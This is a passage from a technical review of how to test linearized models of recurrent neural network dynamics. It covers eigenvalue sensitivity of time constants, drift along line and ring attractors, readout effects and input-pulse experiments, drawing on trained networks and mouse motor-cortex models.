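The 1% change in the weights lengthens the fast time constant by half a percent but cuts the slow one from infinity to 100. Changing the weights further, to −0.98, lengthens the fast one by another half percent and halves the slow one to 50.

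The same sensitivity appears in any network that runs in discrete steps. Differentiating τ = −1/ln|λ| shows that, for |λ| near 1, a small error Δλ in the eigenvalue changes the time constant by about τ²Δλ, a relative error of τΔλ. An error of 0.001 therefore changes a time constant of 10 steps by about 1% and one of 100 steps by about 10%, and it can halve one of 1,000 steps. Predicting a time constant of 1,000 steps to within 10% requires an eigenvalue accurate to 0.0001.

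Rounding, a slightly wrong input or a Jacobian taken at a neighboring point on the line can each cause errors of this size. A twofold mismatch in the time constant is thus weak evidence against the linear account when the constant is 1,000 steps, but strong evidence when it is 5 steps. It may even be unclear whether a mode grows or shrinks. Over 100 steps, a mode with λ = 0.9995 shrinks by 5% and one with λ = 1.0005 grows by 5%, and a tester whose measurements are accurate to only 5% could not reliably tell them apart.

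### Pushes along a curved attractor

The two-unit attractor is straight, but attractors in trained networks usually bend, and one that stores an angle has to close into a ring. A push moves the state in a straight line, so it leaves a curved attractor even if it starts out tangent to it. The fast modes then pull the state back toward the attractor. If the attractor curves like a circle of radius ρ, a small push of size ε puts the state about ε²/(2ρ) away from the attractor. This distance is one form of the quadratic error that limits the size of a push.

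A ring attractor from Ságodi and colleagues makes the effect easy to calculate. In polar coordinates it follows dr/dt = r(1 − r) and dθ/dt = 0, so the distance from the center returns to 1 and the angle never changes. The memory is perfect. A tester who pushes the state along the tangent at one point and keeps measuring along that same straight direction would get these values:

| Size of push | Distance from the ring just after the push | Reading once the state is back on the ring | Apparent loss |
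|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0995 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.118 | 0.447 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.707 | 29% |

After a push of 0.5, the reading falls to 0.465 in the first time unit. A line fitted to that period would give a time constant of about 14, although the true one is infinite. The tester can avoid this error by starting the fit after the fast modes have decayed, or by measuring position along the ring (here, the angle θ). The tester can also start the second copy at a neighboring point on the attractor, so that it never leaves the attractor.

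Averaging two runs with equal and opposite pushes reveals the curvature. As both states return to the ring, their average moves 0.106 toward the center for pushes of 0.5.

### Measuring drift at many points

Subtracting an undisplaced copy isolates the effect of the push, but it also removes the drift, which can itself destroy the memory. The subtraction would be misleading for the last network in the two-unit table, whose slow eigenvalue of −0.00005 predicts a time constant of 20,000 time units. The displacement test would confirm this prediction, since more than 99.7% of the difference between the copies remains after 50 time units. In that time, however, both copies drift by 0.35, a quarter of the line's length, and a state that starts in the middle reaches the end after about 100 time units.

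This is because the drift is the velocity v(s) at position s along the line, while the slow eigenvalue is approximately the slope of v. Two nearby states move at slightly different velocities, so the gap between them changes at a rate set by that slope. In the network with both weights at −0.99, v is −0.01 times the distance from the middle, and its slope is the eigenvalue, −0.01. In the last network, v is about 0.007 everywhere, so its slope is almost zero.

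One decay fit measures the slope of v at one point. Measuring v itself at many points gives its slope everywhere, as well as the fixed points and the direction in which the memory moves between them. The procedure is:

1. Start from states recorded during the task, hold the input constant, and let the network run until the fast modes have decayed.
2. Order the resulting states by their position along the attractor.
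3. Run the network briefly from each state without a push, and record how far and in which direction it moves along the attractor.
4. Mark the places where the direction reverses. If the movement on both sides points toward such a place, it is an attracting fixed point, and if it points away, a saddle.
5. At a sample of points, push the state across the attractor and check that it returns.
6. Predict from v where a state will be at the end of a task-length run, and compare this with the network.

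The measurements also test whether the linear models are consistent with each other. At each slow point, the model's constant term predicts the velocity and its eigenvalue predicts how the velocity changes with displacement, so the two together predict the velocity at the next point. A model that fits the decay at its own point can still fail this test.

The fastest drift limits how much memory a network can lose. Ságodi and colleagues write φ for the movement along the attractor and ‖φ‖ for its highest speed. After time t, the average distance between a state and its starting position, taken over all starting points, is at most t‖φ‖. All three altered two-unit networks have nearly the same highest speed, about 0.007, so the bound after 50 time units is about 0.35 for each. The actual average distance is 0.31 in the network that drifts toward one end and 0.14 in the other two.

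How much information the network retains in the long run depends on the direction of drift. With weights of −0.99, every state ends in the middle of the line, so the network eventually loses all information about where the state started. With weights of −1.01, the network still retains which half of the line the state started in.

On a ring, a network with a shorter time constant can have the better long-term memory. Suppose the angle drifts as dθ/dt = −A sin(nθ), which gives n attracting fixed points with saddles between them. With A = 0.001 radians per time unit, the time constant at the attracting points is 250 time units for n = 4 and 62.5 for n = 16. Both rings have the same top drift speed and lose accuracy equally fast at first. Drift stops at the nearest attracting point, so the error can't exceed 45 degrees in the first ring or about 11 degrees in the second. A tester who compared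 only the time constants would therefore choose the less accurate network for long memories.

Pushes across the attractor also need several starting points. Ságodi and colleagues examined ten-unit networks whose ring was constructed by prescribing three fixed points and their eigenvalues. All three points attracted states from every direction. States pushed by 0.01 within the plane of the ring returned to it, but from other points on the ring, pushes of just 0.00001 in random directions typically sent the state away permanently. Testing only the three prescribed points would have missed this instability.

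In noisy networks, some of the drift is random. Burak and Fiete simulated their model with randomly timed spikes and found that the squared drift distance grew in proportion to time, and more slowly in larger networks. With about 10,000 neurons and connected edges, they estimated that the pattern would take about 400 seconds to drift by half its period. Giving two copies of the network the same noise hides this drift as well, so the tester has to measure it in single runs. Averaging the signed movement over many runs from the same point gives the systematic part of the drift, and the spread between runs gives the random part.

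### Drift in trained networks

Sussillo and Barak followed the drift in a 100-unit network trained to average its last two inputs. The task requires two stored values, so the ideal solution is a plane of fixed points. The trained network had a curved two-dimensional surface of slow points instead. At every slow point, two modes had eigenvalues near zero and the other 98 decayed quickly.

They started the network from slow points with q of at most 10⁻⁷ and ran it for 1,000 seconds, compared with about 30 for a normal trial. The long runs revealed a slow flow organized by two fixed points on the surface. One attracted states from both directions along the surface, and the other was a saddle. At the upper limit of q = 10⁻⁷, the state moves by 0.00045 per second, which would carry it about 0.013 during a trial and 0.45 in 1,000 seconds. A flow that is negligible during the task can therefore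 still determine where the state ends up.

Sussillo and Barak also added random noise to each of the network's recurrent weights. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.006, the surface stayed in roughly the same place, but the state moved along it faster and the output drifted visibly. One fixed point now lay away from the surface. The output's mean squared error still averaged less than 0.01. Ságodi and colleagues point out that Sussillo and Barak did not explain why the surface survived, and that the persistent manifold theorem explains it.

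To see what training produces more generally, Ságodi and colleagues trained networks to remember an angle. In one task the network tracked a direction by adding up turning speeds over 256 steps. In another it remembered a target on a circle for 50 to 400 steps. They used simple recurrent networks with ReLU, tanh or rectified tanh activations, as well as LSTMs and GRUs. For each type they trained ten networks at each of three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units, or half that for LSTMs). They added random noise to the states throughout training, which favors solutions that pull the state back after a disturbance.

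They then ran each network without noise for 16 times the length of the task, fitted a smooth closed curve through the slow states, and measured the direction of movement at 1,024 points on it. In the networks that had learned the task well, they found a slow attracting structure that matched the stored angle. It was usually a ring on which attracting fixed points alternated with saddles. Less often, the state followed limit cycles (closed paths that it repeats forever), which lay on a slow torus around a repelling ring. In two example networks with fixed points, the largest eigenvalue fluctuated around zero along the ring, with a clear gap between it and the second largest.

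After 256 steps, the average error in the tracking task was below t‖φ‖ in the networks analyzed. This is a weak test of the theory, since no state can travel farther than its top speed allows, but a violation would have shown that the fitted curve missed a fast stretch of the ring. Networks with similar errors at 256 steps could differ greatly later, and the final error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, as the ring calculation above suggests. All these measurements come from undisturbed runs, so they test the drift along the ring more directly than the decay across it.

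Some architectures seem to produce flatter rings than others. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained networks on versions of the same two tasks, with five random seeds per configuration. In these networks, a second group of units divides the input to each memory unit by a measure of the network's overall activity. Neuroscientists observe this kind of scaling, called divisive normalization, in many parts of the cortex.

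In the memory task, most fixed points on the ring were marginal, which Gu and colleagues define as having a largest eigenvalue magnitude within 0.001 of 1. The largest movement of the output in one step was between about 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. The GRUs and LSTMs did not learn this task, so they were compared with the networks with division on the tracking task. In that task, the GRUs' and LSTMs' rings broke up into alternating attracting points and saddles, and their maximum drift speed was higher than that of the networks with division.

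Modes labeled "marginal" can behave very differently over the length of this task. Over the longest delay, 400 steps, a mode with λ = 0.999 shrinks by 33% and one with λ = 1.001 grows by 49%. The drift speeds are more informative than the label. On a circle of radius 1, a drift of 10⁻³ per step allows an error of up to 0.4, or about 23 degrees, over 400 steps, while 10⁻⁴ per step allows about 2 degrees.

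But Gu and colleagues measured these speeds through the output, starting from states at the end of a trial, when the network is already reporting the angle. During the delay, the correct output is zero for every angle, so the output would barely show a drifting memory. Displacing the state during the delay and then checking which angle the network reports would test the memory itself.

They also replaced the division with subtraction. The subtractive networks had equally marginal rings in the memory task, so holding a fixed value does not require division. But in the tracking task, their rings had many more attracting fixed points.

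When Gu and colleagues extended the tracking task to 2,048 steps, those attracting fixed points limited the error of the subtractive and gated networks, while the error of the networks with division kept growing. Gu and colleagues call a ring with separate attracting points shattered, whereas Ságodi and colleagues count it as an approximate continuous attractor. The two descriptions are compatible, because such a ring can work like a continuous attractor as long as the drift between its fixed points is small compared with the error the task allows.

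## Predicting and checking the effect on the output

A memory can drift or decay without any visible change in the network's output, so a tester has to predict and measure the output separately from the state. The prediction follows from the linearized model in two lines. Let the raw output be y = w·x + b, where w holds the readout weights and b is a constant. Subtracting the undisplaced copy's output from the displaced copy's removes b and leaves w·δₖ. Splitting δₖ into modes gives

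Δyₖ = Σₐ λₐᵏ (w·rₐ)(ℓₐ·δ₀).

The new factor, w·rₐ, determines how strongly mode a affects the output. After a push of size ε along rₐ, only one term remains:

Δyₖ = ε λₐᵏ (w·rₐ).

A network with several outputs has one vector w for each output. In an LSTM, the readout usually uses only the hidden values, so the entries of w for the cell values are zero. For a complex pair, the change in the output is ε|λ|ᵏ(cos(kθ) w·p − sin(kθ) w·q). This change can pass through zero while the mode is still large, so a zero at one step does not show that the output does not depend on the mode.

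### A slow mode and a fast mode

Suppose w and both eigenvectors have length 1. The slow mode has λ = 0.99 and an overlap w·r of 0.05, and the fast mode has λ = 0.5 and an overlap of 0.9. The table gives the change in output divided by the size of the push.

| Steps after the push | Push along the slow mode | Push along the fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
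| 5 | 0.048 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 0.018 | under 10⁻³⁰ |

At first, the fast push moves the output 18 times as far as the slow push does, but from step 5 on the slow push has the larger effect. After 100 steps, only the slow push has any effect. Summed over all steps, the slow push changes the output more (5.0 against 1.8).

The effect of a push therefore depends on when the network produces its output. The text classifiers of Aitken and colleagues compute theirs only after the last word. In such a network, a push along the fast mode 20 words before the end would have practically no effect on the output.

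A push with equal amounts of both modes changes the output by 0.95 at first and by 0.046 after ten steps. At that point 90% of the push's slow part is still in the state, but a tester who watched only the output would conclude that 95% of the whole push had decayed.

Predictions for small overlaps also have the largest relative errors. An error of one degree in the direction of r can change the overlap by about 0.017, which is a third of the slow mode's overlap but only 2% of the fast mode's. In a network of 100 units, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.1 with w, so the slow mode in this example is less visible in the output than a random direction would usually be.

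### Comparing the state with the output

If the state and the output both follow the prediction, the linearized model correctly describes how the mode contributes to the output near that point. Dividing Δyₖ by the left-eigenvector reading ℓₐ·δₖ tests this contribution separately from the eigenvalue. After a push along rₐ, the ratio should equal w·rₐ at every step. If it stays at w·rₐ but the mode decays at the wrong rate, the predicted eigenvalue is wrong but the predicted effect of the mode on the output is correct. If the ratio changes over time, other modes are contributing to the output.

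The state may also decay as predicted while the output barely changes because w·rₐ is close to zero, and this counts as a successful prediction. In a network with 100 units and three outputs, for example, 97 of the 100 dimensions have no immediate effect on any output. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) studies networks that store three bits. It projects the state onto the directions that affect the readout and onto those that don't, and plots the movement per step in each. It also measures how much of the output recovers after the state is disturbed.

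A displacement that has no effect on the output while the input is constant may still affect it later in the task, if the displacement persists until a new input changes the Jacobian. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues cite motor cortex as an example, where activity that prepares a movement runs along directions that do not drive the muscles but still affect how the animal carries out the movement. The tester can check for this by displacing the state and then running the rest of the task, including its later inputs.

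A push at right angles to w can still change the output later, because the condition w·δ₀ = 0 rules out only an immediate change. With the non-normal 2×2 matrix used earlier, [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.8]], and a readout of the first coordinate only, a push of (0, 1) has no immediate effect on the output but changes it by 1 after one step and by 2.7 after six. The linearized model predicts these changes exactly as w·Jᵏδ₀. To change the output most after k steps, the tester pushes in the direction of wJᵏ, where w is treated as a row vector.

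The linearized model predicts that a push along a single eigenvector with w·rₐ = 0 won't change the output at any step. If the output does change, either the computed eigenvector is slightly wrong or curvature has moved part of the push into a mode that affects the output. Doubling the size of the push, ε, doubles the change if the eigenvector is wrong and quadruples it if the effect is quadratic.

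### Raw outputs, probabilities and choices

Many networks convert their raw outputs into a choice or a set of probabilities, and both conversions distort the effect of a push. If the network chooses "right" whenever the raw output is positive, a change of −0.01 reverses the choice when the output is 0.005 but not when it is 0.5. Whether the same push changes the choice therefore depends mainly on how close the output was to the threshold.

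Classifiers commonly use softmax, a function that turns raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. With two categories, the probability of one is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its raw output minus the other's. Raising d by 0.1 increases the probability from 50% to 52.5% if d was 0, but only from 99.75% to 99.78% if d was 6.

Softmax can also produce a false time constant. Suppose a push lowers d from 6 to 0, and this change then decays with λ = 0.9. After five steps, 59% of the change in d remains, but only 15% of the change in probability does. Calculating the time constant from the probabilities would therefore give 2.7 steps instead of 9.5.

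Adding the same amount to every raw output leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities also don't reveal a push that shifts all the outputs equally. The tester should therefore compare the raw outputs with the prediction, and report probabilities or choices separately to show how much the push matters for the task.

### Input pulses and the left eigenvector

Experimenters often disturb a network through its input instead of changing its state directly. In a network that runs in steps, an input change Δu that lasts one step displaces the state by BΔu, where B is the input Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the input. The amount of mode a in this displacement is ℓₐ·BΔu. On an ideal line attractor, only the part of the displacement in the mode along the line lasts.

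Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, applied this idea to rats and to trained networks. They call the left eigenvector of the slow mode the selection vector, because it determines which inputs the network accumulates. Their networks follow

τₙ dx/dt = −x + tanh(Wx + i),

where τₙ is the time constant of a single unit, W holds the recurrent weights and i is the input to each unit. Linearizing this equation turns the input term into Di, where D is a diagonal matrix with the slope of each unit's activation function. A pulse therefore displaces the state along Di. If two units have slopes of 1 and 0.1, an equal pulse to both moves the first ten times as far as the second. A tester who wants to push along r through the input has to divide each entry of r by the unit's slope, which becomes impractical when units are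 saturated.

The length of the pulse matters too. If a mode has time constant τₐ, a constant pulse of duration T builds up an amount

(ℓₐ·Di)(τₐ/τₙ)(1 − e^(−T/τₐ)).

With τₙ = 40 milliseconds and T = 100 milliseconds, the factor after ℓₐ·Di is 0.92 for a mode that fades in 40 milliseconds and 2.4 for one that fades in a second. Long pulses therefore favor slow modes, unlike direct displacements.

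In Pagan and colleagues' task, a rat hears a 1.3-second series of randomly timed sounds. Each comes from the left or right and has a high or low pitch. Depending on the context, the rat has to report which side or which pitch was more common. A sound should therefore shift the stored decision more when its feature is relevant. Writing s for the selection vector and i for the displacement a sound causes (now including the slopes), the lasting effect is s·i, and the difference between the contexts is

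s₁·i₁ − s₂·i₂ = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī,

where Δ marks the difference between the relevant context (1) and the irrelevant one (2), and a bar marks their average. The researchers split Δi further into a part along the line attractor and a part perpendicular to it. Only the parallel part makes the contexts differ immediately along the line.

Suppose the line runs along (1, 0) and the selection vector is (1, 1) in both contexts. A relevant sound displaces the state by (0.2, 0.8) and an irrelevant one by (0.2, −0.2). Both move the state by 0.2 along the line at first. After the fast mode has decayed, the displacement along the line is 1.0 for the relevant sound and 0 for the irrelevant one. A tester who measured only the initial displacement along the line would miss this difference.

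Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 units on a version of the task. A linear readout gave one raw output, whose sign at the end of the trial was the network's choice. Near the fixed points, one eigenvalue was close to zero and all the others had negative real parts. Most networks relied mainly on a change in the selection vector between contexts. The researchers then built networks that used the other mechanisms and found that their average activity looked much the same, but responses to single pulses distinguished mechanisms that act immediately from those that act gradually.

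This conclusion depends on the choice of state variable. If the state is each unit's summed input instead of its activity, the pulse no longer passes through the slopes, so the same network's context dependence appears entirely as a change in the selection vector.

The researchers could not measure the selection vector in rats, so they tested a consequence of the theory. If the difference between relevant and irrelevant sounds grows slowly in the brain, sounds just before the decision should affect choices almost equally in both contexts. They estimated this growth from the neural responses of seven rats and compared it with how the influence of sounds on choices changed over a trial. The two measures were correlated as predicted (r = −0.73), even though they came from sounds in different halves of the trial. The result supports the idea that the brain needs time to sort relevant from irrelevant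 input, but it does not show whether the selection vector or the input changes. The sample is also small, with 14 data points from seven animals.

### Effective and ineffective pushes

Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, prove that in some networks most directions cannot affect the computation. Their networks have the same form as Pagan and colleagues', but the recurrent weights are a product W = ME in which E has only K rows, so the state affects the recurrent input only through the K numbers in Ex. A push δ₀ with Eδ₀ = 0 leaves these numbers unchanged, so it changes the velocity only by −δ₀/τₙ. The push then decays as e^(−t/τₙ) without affecting the computation.

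This result needs no Taylor expansion and holds for pushes of any size. In a network of 100 units with K = 2, it applies to 98 dimensions of the state space. The output may still change briefly, by (w·δ₀)e^(−t/τₙ), unless the readout also depends on the state only through Ex.

The theorem also explains why a neuron's activity can be a poor guide to its influence. M determines how strongly each neuron's activity reflects the stored values, and E determines how strongly the neuron can change them. In the linearized model, every mode whose decay rate differs from a single neuron's has a right eigenvector built from the columns of M, weighted by the slopes, and a left eigenvector built from the rows of E. A neuron can therefore have a large entry in the right eigenvector and a zero in the left one.

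Dinc and colleagues demonstrated this in a network that stored two bits. They added 100 neurons whose activity reflected the stored bits but whose entries in E were zero. They then added random connections among all the neurons, about twice as strong as the original ones, so that the theorem no longer applied exactly. Disturbing the original neurons changed the stored bits, but when they disturbed the added neurons, the bits stayed the same and the network soon returned to its earlier state.

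The demonstration used one example network, and the researchers had to add the ineffective neurons by hand. The networks they trained to store three bits contained few, if any, such neurons, and the weights in M and E were strongly correlated across neurons. So in networks trained on a single task, neurons that reflect the memory usually also influence it. Dinc and colleagues predict that effective disturbances in the brain will be confined to a few dimensions even where neural activity spans many.

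### Pushes that flip a choice in networks fitted to mouse cortex

In November 2025, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues reported that pushes along directions that seemed irrelevant to the output can have large effects. They used recordings from mice that heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds and then licked to the left or right. The recordings covered 7,884 neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area that mice need to hold a choice in memory. They trained networks for each hemisphere, with one unit per recorded neuron, to reproduce the neurons' average activity.

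Recurrent connections in these networks operate through a small number of perpendicular directions, ten in the main model. Three represent the tone, the choice and the response. The state's position along the other seven, called residual directions, barely differs between left and right trials. The output was the state's position along the choice direction, so displacing the state along a residual direction does not change the output at first.

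The pushes were 100-millisecond input pulses with strengths from −15 to 15, delivered at 12 different points during the delay. The researchers withheld the signal to lick and let each network run for 0.9 seconds past the signal's usual time. They counted a choice as flipped if the final output was near the other choice's usual endpoint, within a quarter of the distance between the left and right endpoints.

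Pulses along the choice direction moved the output immediately, but the effect mostly decayed and the network returned to its original path. The choice became easier to flip late in the delay. Pulses along a few residual directions flipped it consistently, although each accounted for only 1–4% of the variance in activity. Random pulses outside all ten directions had no effect at comparable strengths. Dinc and colleagues' theorem predicts this last result, because the recurrent connections do not transmit displacements outside the ten directions.

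The pattern also held for pulses to groups of neurons. Disturbing the 20 to 30 neurons most aligned with an influential residual direction removed the difference between left and right trials, whereas disturbing the neurons most aligned with the choice direction reduced it only during the pulse. Yet the neurons aligned with the choice direction fired more (14 spikes per second versus 4), and their firing rates differed far more between left and right trials (by 15 spikes per second versus 0.3).

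Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues attribute the flips to transient growth. The networks' interaction matrices have a mean Henrici index of 0.78, which is compatible with this explanation, but pulses along the matrices' Schur directions provide more direct evidence. Pulses along directions with positive eigenvalues strongly affected the choice early in the delay, while pulses along directions with negative eigenvalues did so mainly near its end.

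Without the signal to lick, the networks settled into one of two end states, one for each choice. At these states, the largest real part of the Jacobian's eigenvalues was negative in all the networks tested, so both states are stable against small pushes. A large push can still carry the state into the other basin, which is consistent with the flips.

The experiment therefore does not test the linearized model at a fixed point. The pulses came while the state was still moving, followed chosen activity directions instead of Jacobian eigenvectors, and were not infinitesimal. A pulse of strength 15 spread evenly over 4,244 units changes each unit's input by only about 0.23, but the changes add up along the pushed direction. Because the units have different slopes, a pulse along a residual direction may also move the output slightly from the start. A direct test would displace the state slightly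 from each end state along the eigenvectors of the Jacobian there, and compare the raw output with ελᵏ(w·r) or its continuous-time equivalent.

The results also concern the fitted networks, not the mice themselves, although the researchers note similar results in earlier experiments that stimulated selected neurons in mice with light.

Qian and Pehlevan added the displacement directly to the state of their memory networks, which avoided the complications of pulses. They tested six strengths from 2 to 12, with both signs, at three times early in the delay, in left and right trials. The flip rate for each direction is the fraction of these 72 combinations that reversed the choice. If positive displacements can flip only left trials and negative ones only right trials, this rate cannot exceed 50%. It also depends on the strengths included, since adding weaker displacements lowers it. Reporting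 the raw output for each strength and sign would avoid both problems and show how the effect grows with strength before the choice flips.

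## How well linear predictions have held in trained networks and in animal brains

No published study appears to have pushed a trained network's state along a range of eigenvectors and plotted the measured decay times against the predicted ones. Hannagan's pushes in the Continuous Thought Machine come closest, but he pushed along the most-stretched directions and measured only the first step. The existing evidence is partial. Researchers have checked where a state goes after it leaves a saddle point, how fast a network oscillates, and how long a linear model approximates the network. In mice, they have stimulated neurons associated with a slow or a fast dimension of a fitted model and recorded whether the effect lasted.

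### Runs that start just off a saddle point

Sussillo and Barak displaced the state along unstable directions in their 1,000-unit network, which stores three bits. Each bit has its own input, which is usually zero but sometimes pulses to +1 or −1, and its own output, which must hold the sign of the latest pulse and ignore the other two inputs. The network therefore needs eight memories, one for each combination of signs.

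Eight of the network's 26 fixed points are memories, which attract nearby states from every direction. Two have four unstable directions, and the other 16 are saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. Sussillo and Barak started the network slightly off each saddle, along the unstable direction, and let it run. The state left the saddle and settled into a memory.

These runs confirm that the saddles are unstable and lie between memories. They barely test the direction of the eigenvector, because almost any small push off a saddle leads to the same outcome once the part of the push along the stable directions has decayed. They also don't test the growth rate, since the researchers plotted the paths without timing them.

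Growth along an unstable direction would be simple to time. In the linearized model, a push of size ε along an unstable eigenvector with a real eigenvalue λ reaches size s after ln(s/ε)/λ time units. With λ = 0.1, growth from 0.001 to 0.1 should take 46 time units. Growth is easier to measure than decay because the push soon becomes much larger than the rounding errors, but the measurement must end before the network's nonlinearity matters. The 999 stable directions would still need decay tests.

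### Frequencies of rhythms

Linear models have predicted the frequencies of oscillating networks well. In Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network, the prediction matched for all 51 target frequencies, from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time. For the four slowest waves, the search found a second fixed point outside the oscillation. The researchers used the one in the middle, as in the other 47 cases. A tester should decide how to choose between fixed points before looking at the eigenvalues.

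In November 2026, Yamaguti and Nakamura published a similar comparison for networks of 100 units that switch between four rhythms after a brief input pulse. They analyzed one of their 20 networks in detail, choosing one in which mostly the same units produce the beta rhythm (14–29 Hz) and the gamma rhythm (30–50 Hz). Near the average activity of each rhythm, they found one fixed point with a single unstable pair of complex eigenvalues. They then started the network at the average activity, ran it for five seconds without input or noise, and measured its output frequency. The last column of the table follows from the eigenvalue magnitudes they report, 1.008 and 1.011 per millisecond.

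| Rhythm | Predicted frequency | Measured frequency | Predicted time constant of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 27.7 Hz | 26.6 Hz | 125 ms |
| Gamma | 34.4 Hz | 32.0 Hz | 91 ms |

The running network oscillated at frequencies 4% and 7% lower than predicted. A five-second run resolves frequencies to about 0.2 Hz, so the differences are too large to be measurement error. A likely cause is that a full-sized oscillation carries units into flatter parts of their activation functions. Yamaguti and Nakamura found that the average slope was lower in the beta rhythm (0.79) than in the gamma rhythm (0.86). Changing only the slopes from the beta to the gamma values raised the predicted frequency from the beta band to the gamma band.

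As with the sine waves, the match in frequency does not test the growth rate. The beta mismatch of 1.1 Hz corresponds to an error of about 0.007 radians per step in the eigenvalue's angle. An error of the same size in the eigenvalue's magnitude could change it from 1.008 to 1.001 and lengthen the time constant of growth from 125 to about 1,000 milliseconds. A tester could check the growth rate by starting the network very close to the fixed point and recording how fast the oscillation builds up.

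### Linear models in place of the network

In a more demanding check, Sussillo and Barak ran their 2,000 linear models in place of the network that averages its last two inputs and compared the results. Whenever a new input arrives, this network has to move the previous input into the memory for the older value and store the new one in its place.

The researchers used the full network to simulate the one-second input pulse, which was too strong for the linear models. From the resulting state, they ran both the network and the linear models for another 20 seconds. At every time step, the linear simulation used the Jacobian and constant term of the slow point closest to its current state. The researchers then decoded the two stored values from both simulations.

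The mean squared difference was 0.074 for the older value and 0.0067 for the new one, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.27 and 0.08 on inputs that range from −1 to 1. The linear models stored the new input fairly well but often misplaced the older one. The network's mean squared error on the task was about 10⁻⁷. The comparison doesn't test the time constants alone, because an error could come from a wrong eigenvalue, from curvature or from switching to an unsuitable slow point.

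Maheswaranathan and colleagues made broader comparisons, training four types of network on three collections of reviews to classify each review as positive or negative. Their main example is the LSTM trained on restaurant and business reviews. If it stores its running total on a line attractor, its state should quickly approach a fixed point when the input stops. They started the network from randomly chosen states it had visited during the task and gave it no input. In every case, the distance the state moved per step, relative to the length of the state vector, approached zero within a few steps.

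This result supports the prediction that most modes decay quickly. But the starting displacements mixed many modes, and the researchers measured speed instead of distance from a fixed point. A state that drifts slowly along the attractor also has a low speed, so the result can't confirm the slow time constants.

Those time constants, about 1,000 and 100 words, were calculated from eigenvalues alone. The study defines the time constant as the absolute value of 1/ln|λ|, so a slowly growing mode gets the same positive number as a slowly decaying one. Nearly all modes were stable, but when |λ| is close to 1, a small difference in its value separates growth from decay. Over an average review, a push along the slowest mode would shrink to 84% of its original size if the mode is stable and grow to 119% if it is unstable. Pushing the state along the slowest eigenvector would show whether the mode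 decays or grows.

The geometry closely matched the line-attractor account. The slowest right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points, which aligned with the readout weights, so moving the state along the line changes the network's output. Almost all combinations of network and data showed the same arrangement, but one simple recurrent network had an unstable oscillation instead.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a one-step error of around 10% when they used the Jacobians at the nearest fixed point and divided the error by the length of the state. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a word moves the state by 8% of its length, a model that predicts no movement has an error of only 8%. Dividing the error by the distance the state moved would show how much of the movement the linear model captures.

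The linear approximation drifted away from the network over many steps and was much less accurate as a classifier. The task does not require nonlinear dynamics. A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, and a classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4% on the restaurant and business reviews, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM. The lower accuracy therefore came from the approximation, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues attribute it to small errors that build up as the network processes a review.

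### Why one step can match while a whole review fails

Let eₖ be the difference between the linear model's state and the network's state after k steps, and let dₖ be the new error that the linear model makes in the next step. If the linear model continues from its own state, then

eₖ₊₁ = J eₖ + dₖ.

In a one-step comparison, the researcher resets the linear model to the network's true state before every step. This removes the carried-over error J eₖ, so the comparison measures only the new error dₖ. In a long run without resets, old errors stay in the state until J shrinks them. For a single mode with eigenvalue λ and the same new error d at every step, the total error after n steps is d(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ). Errors that vary randomly around zero partly cancel. The table shows the totals after 175 steps.

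| Eigenvalue | Same error d at every step | Random errors of typical size d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 d | 1.2 d |
| 0.99 | 83 d | 7 d |
| 0.999 | 161 d | 12 d |

Errors along fast modes decay almost at once, but errors barely decay along the slowest mode, where the sentiment network stores its running total. If each step adds an error equal to 1% of the effect of one strongly positive word, the total error by the end of the review is 1.6 times the effect of that word, enough to reverse a close decision.

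Another disadvantage of a single linear model is that it uses one Jacobian for the whole run, while the slow direction changes along a curved line of fixed points. The one-step comparison avoided this by switching to the nearest fixed point at each step.

Even if a linear model is a poor substitute for the network during a long review, it could still accurately predict how small pushes decay. The displacement test compares two copies of the real network, and subtracting one from the other removes the errors they share. At a smooth fixed point with constant input, the remaining error at each step is proportional to the square of the distance between the copies.

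A one-step match is weak evidence about slow time constants. Replacing an eigenvalue of 0.999 with 0.998 halves the time constant but changes the size of the mode after one step by only 0.1%. A comparison with errors of around 10% can't detect such a difference.

### Training a network together with its linear model

In 2021, *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* addressed the accumulating errors by training the nonlinear network alongside a linear model that uses the network's Jacobian. At every step, a small auxiliary network outputs a new point at which to compute this Jacobian. Training penalizes points that are not fixed or slow, and any difference between the linear model's state and the network's.

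The paper compares this method with ordinary linearization on two tasks, with ten training runs for each method. The ordinary linear models diverged in long runs, so the researchers reset them to the true state before every step. The jointly trained models ran all 25 steps of a trial without a reset and still had a much smaller average error.

A run of 25 steps is short, however, and one of the tasks, a version of the three-bit task, hardly required memory. Each input was nonzero two thirds of the time, so a given bit had only about a 0.4% chance of going five steps without a new input. The other task, adding up one of two noisy inputs, is a better test of slow modes because every error affects the final sum. On this task, the linear model used a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1, and all its other modes decayed quickly.

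The joint training also changed how the memory network solved its task. A network trained in the ordinary way had stable fixed points with saddles between them, as in Sussillo and Barak's study. The jointly trained network had eight fixed points on the border of stability, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. Joint training produced the same change when it started from the weights of a network already trained in the ordinary way. On the addition task, the two kinds of training gave much the same solution.

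The method therefore produces networks that a linear account fits well. Its results are weaker evidence about ordinary networks, since some of those may work in ways that the joint training would have removed. Displacing the states of jointly trained and ordinary networks by equal amounts would show how much the joint training improves predictions of decay.

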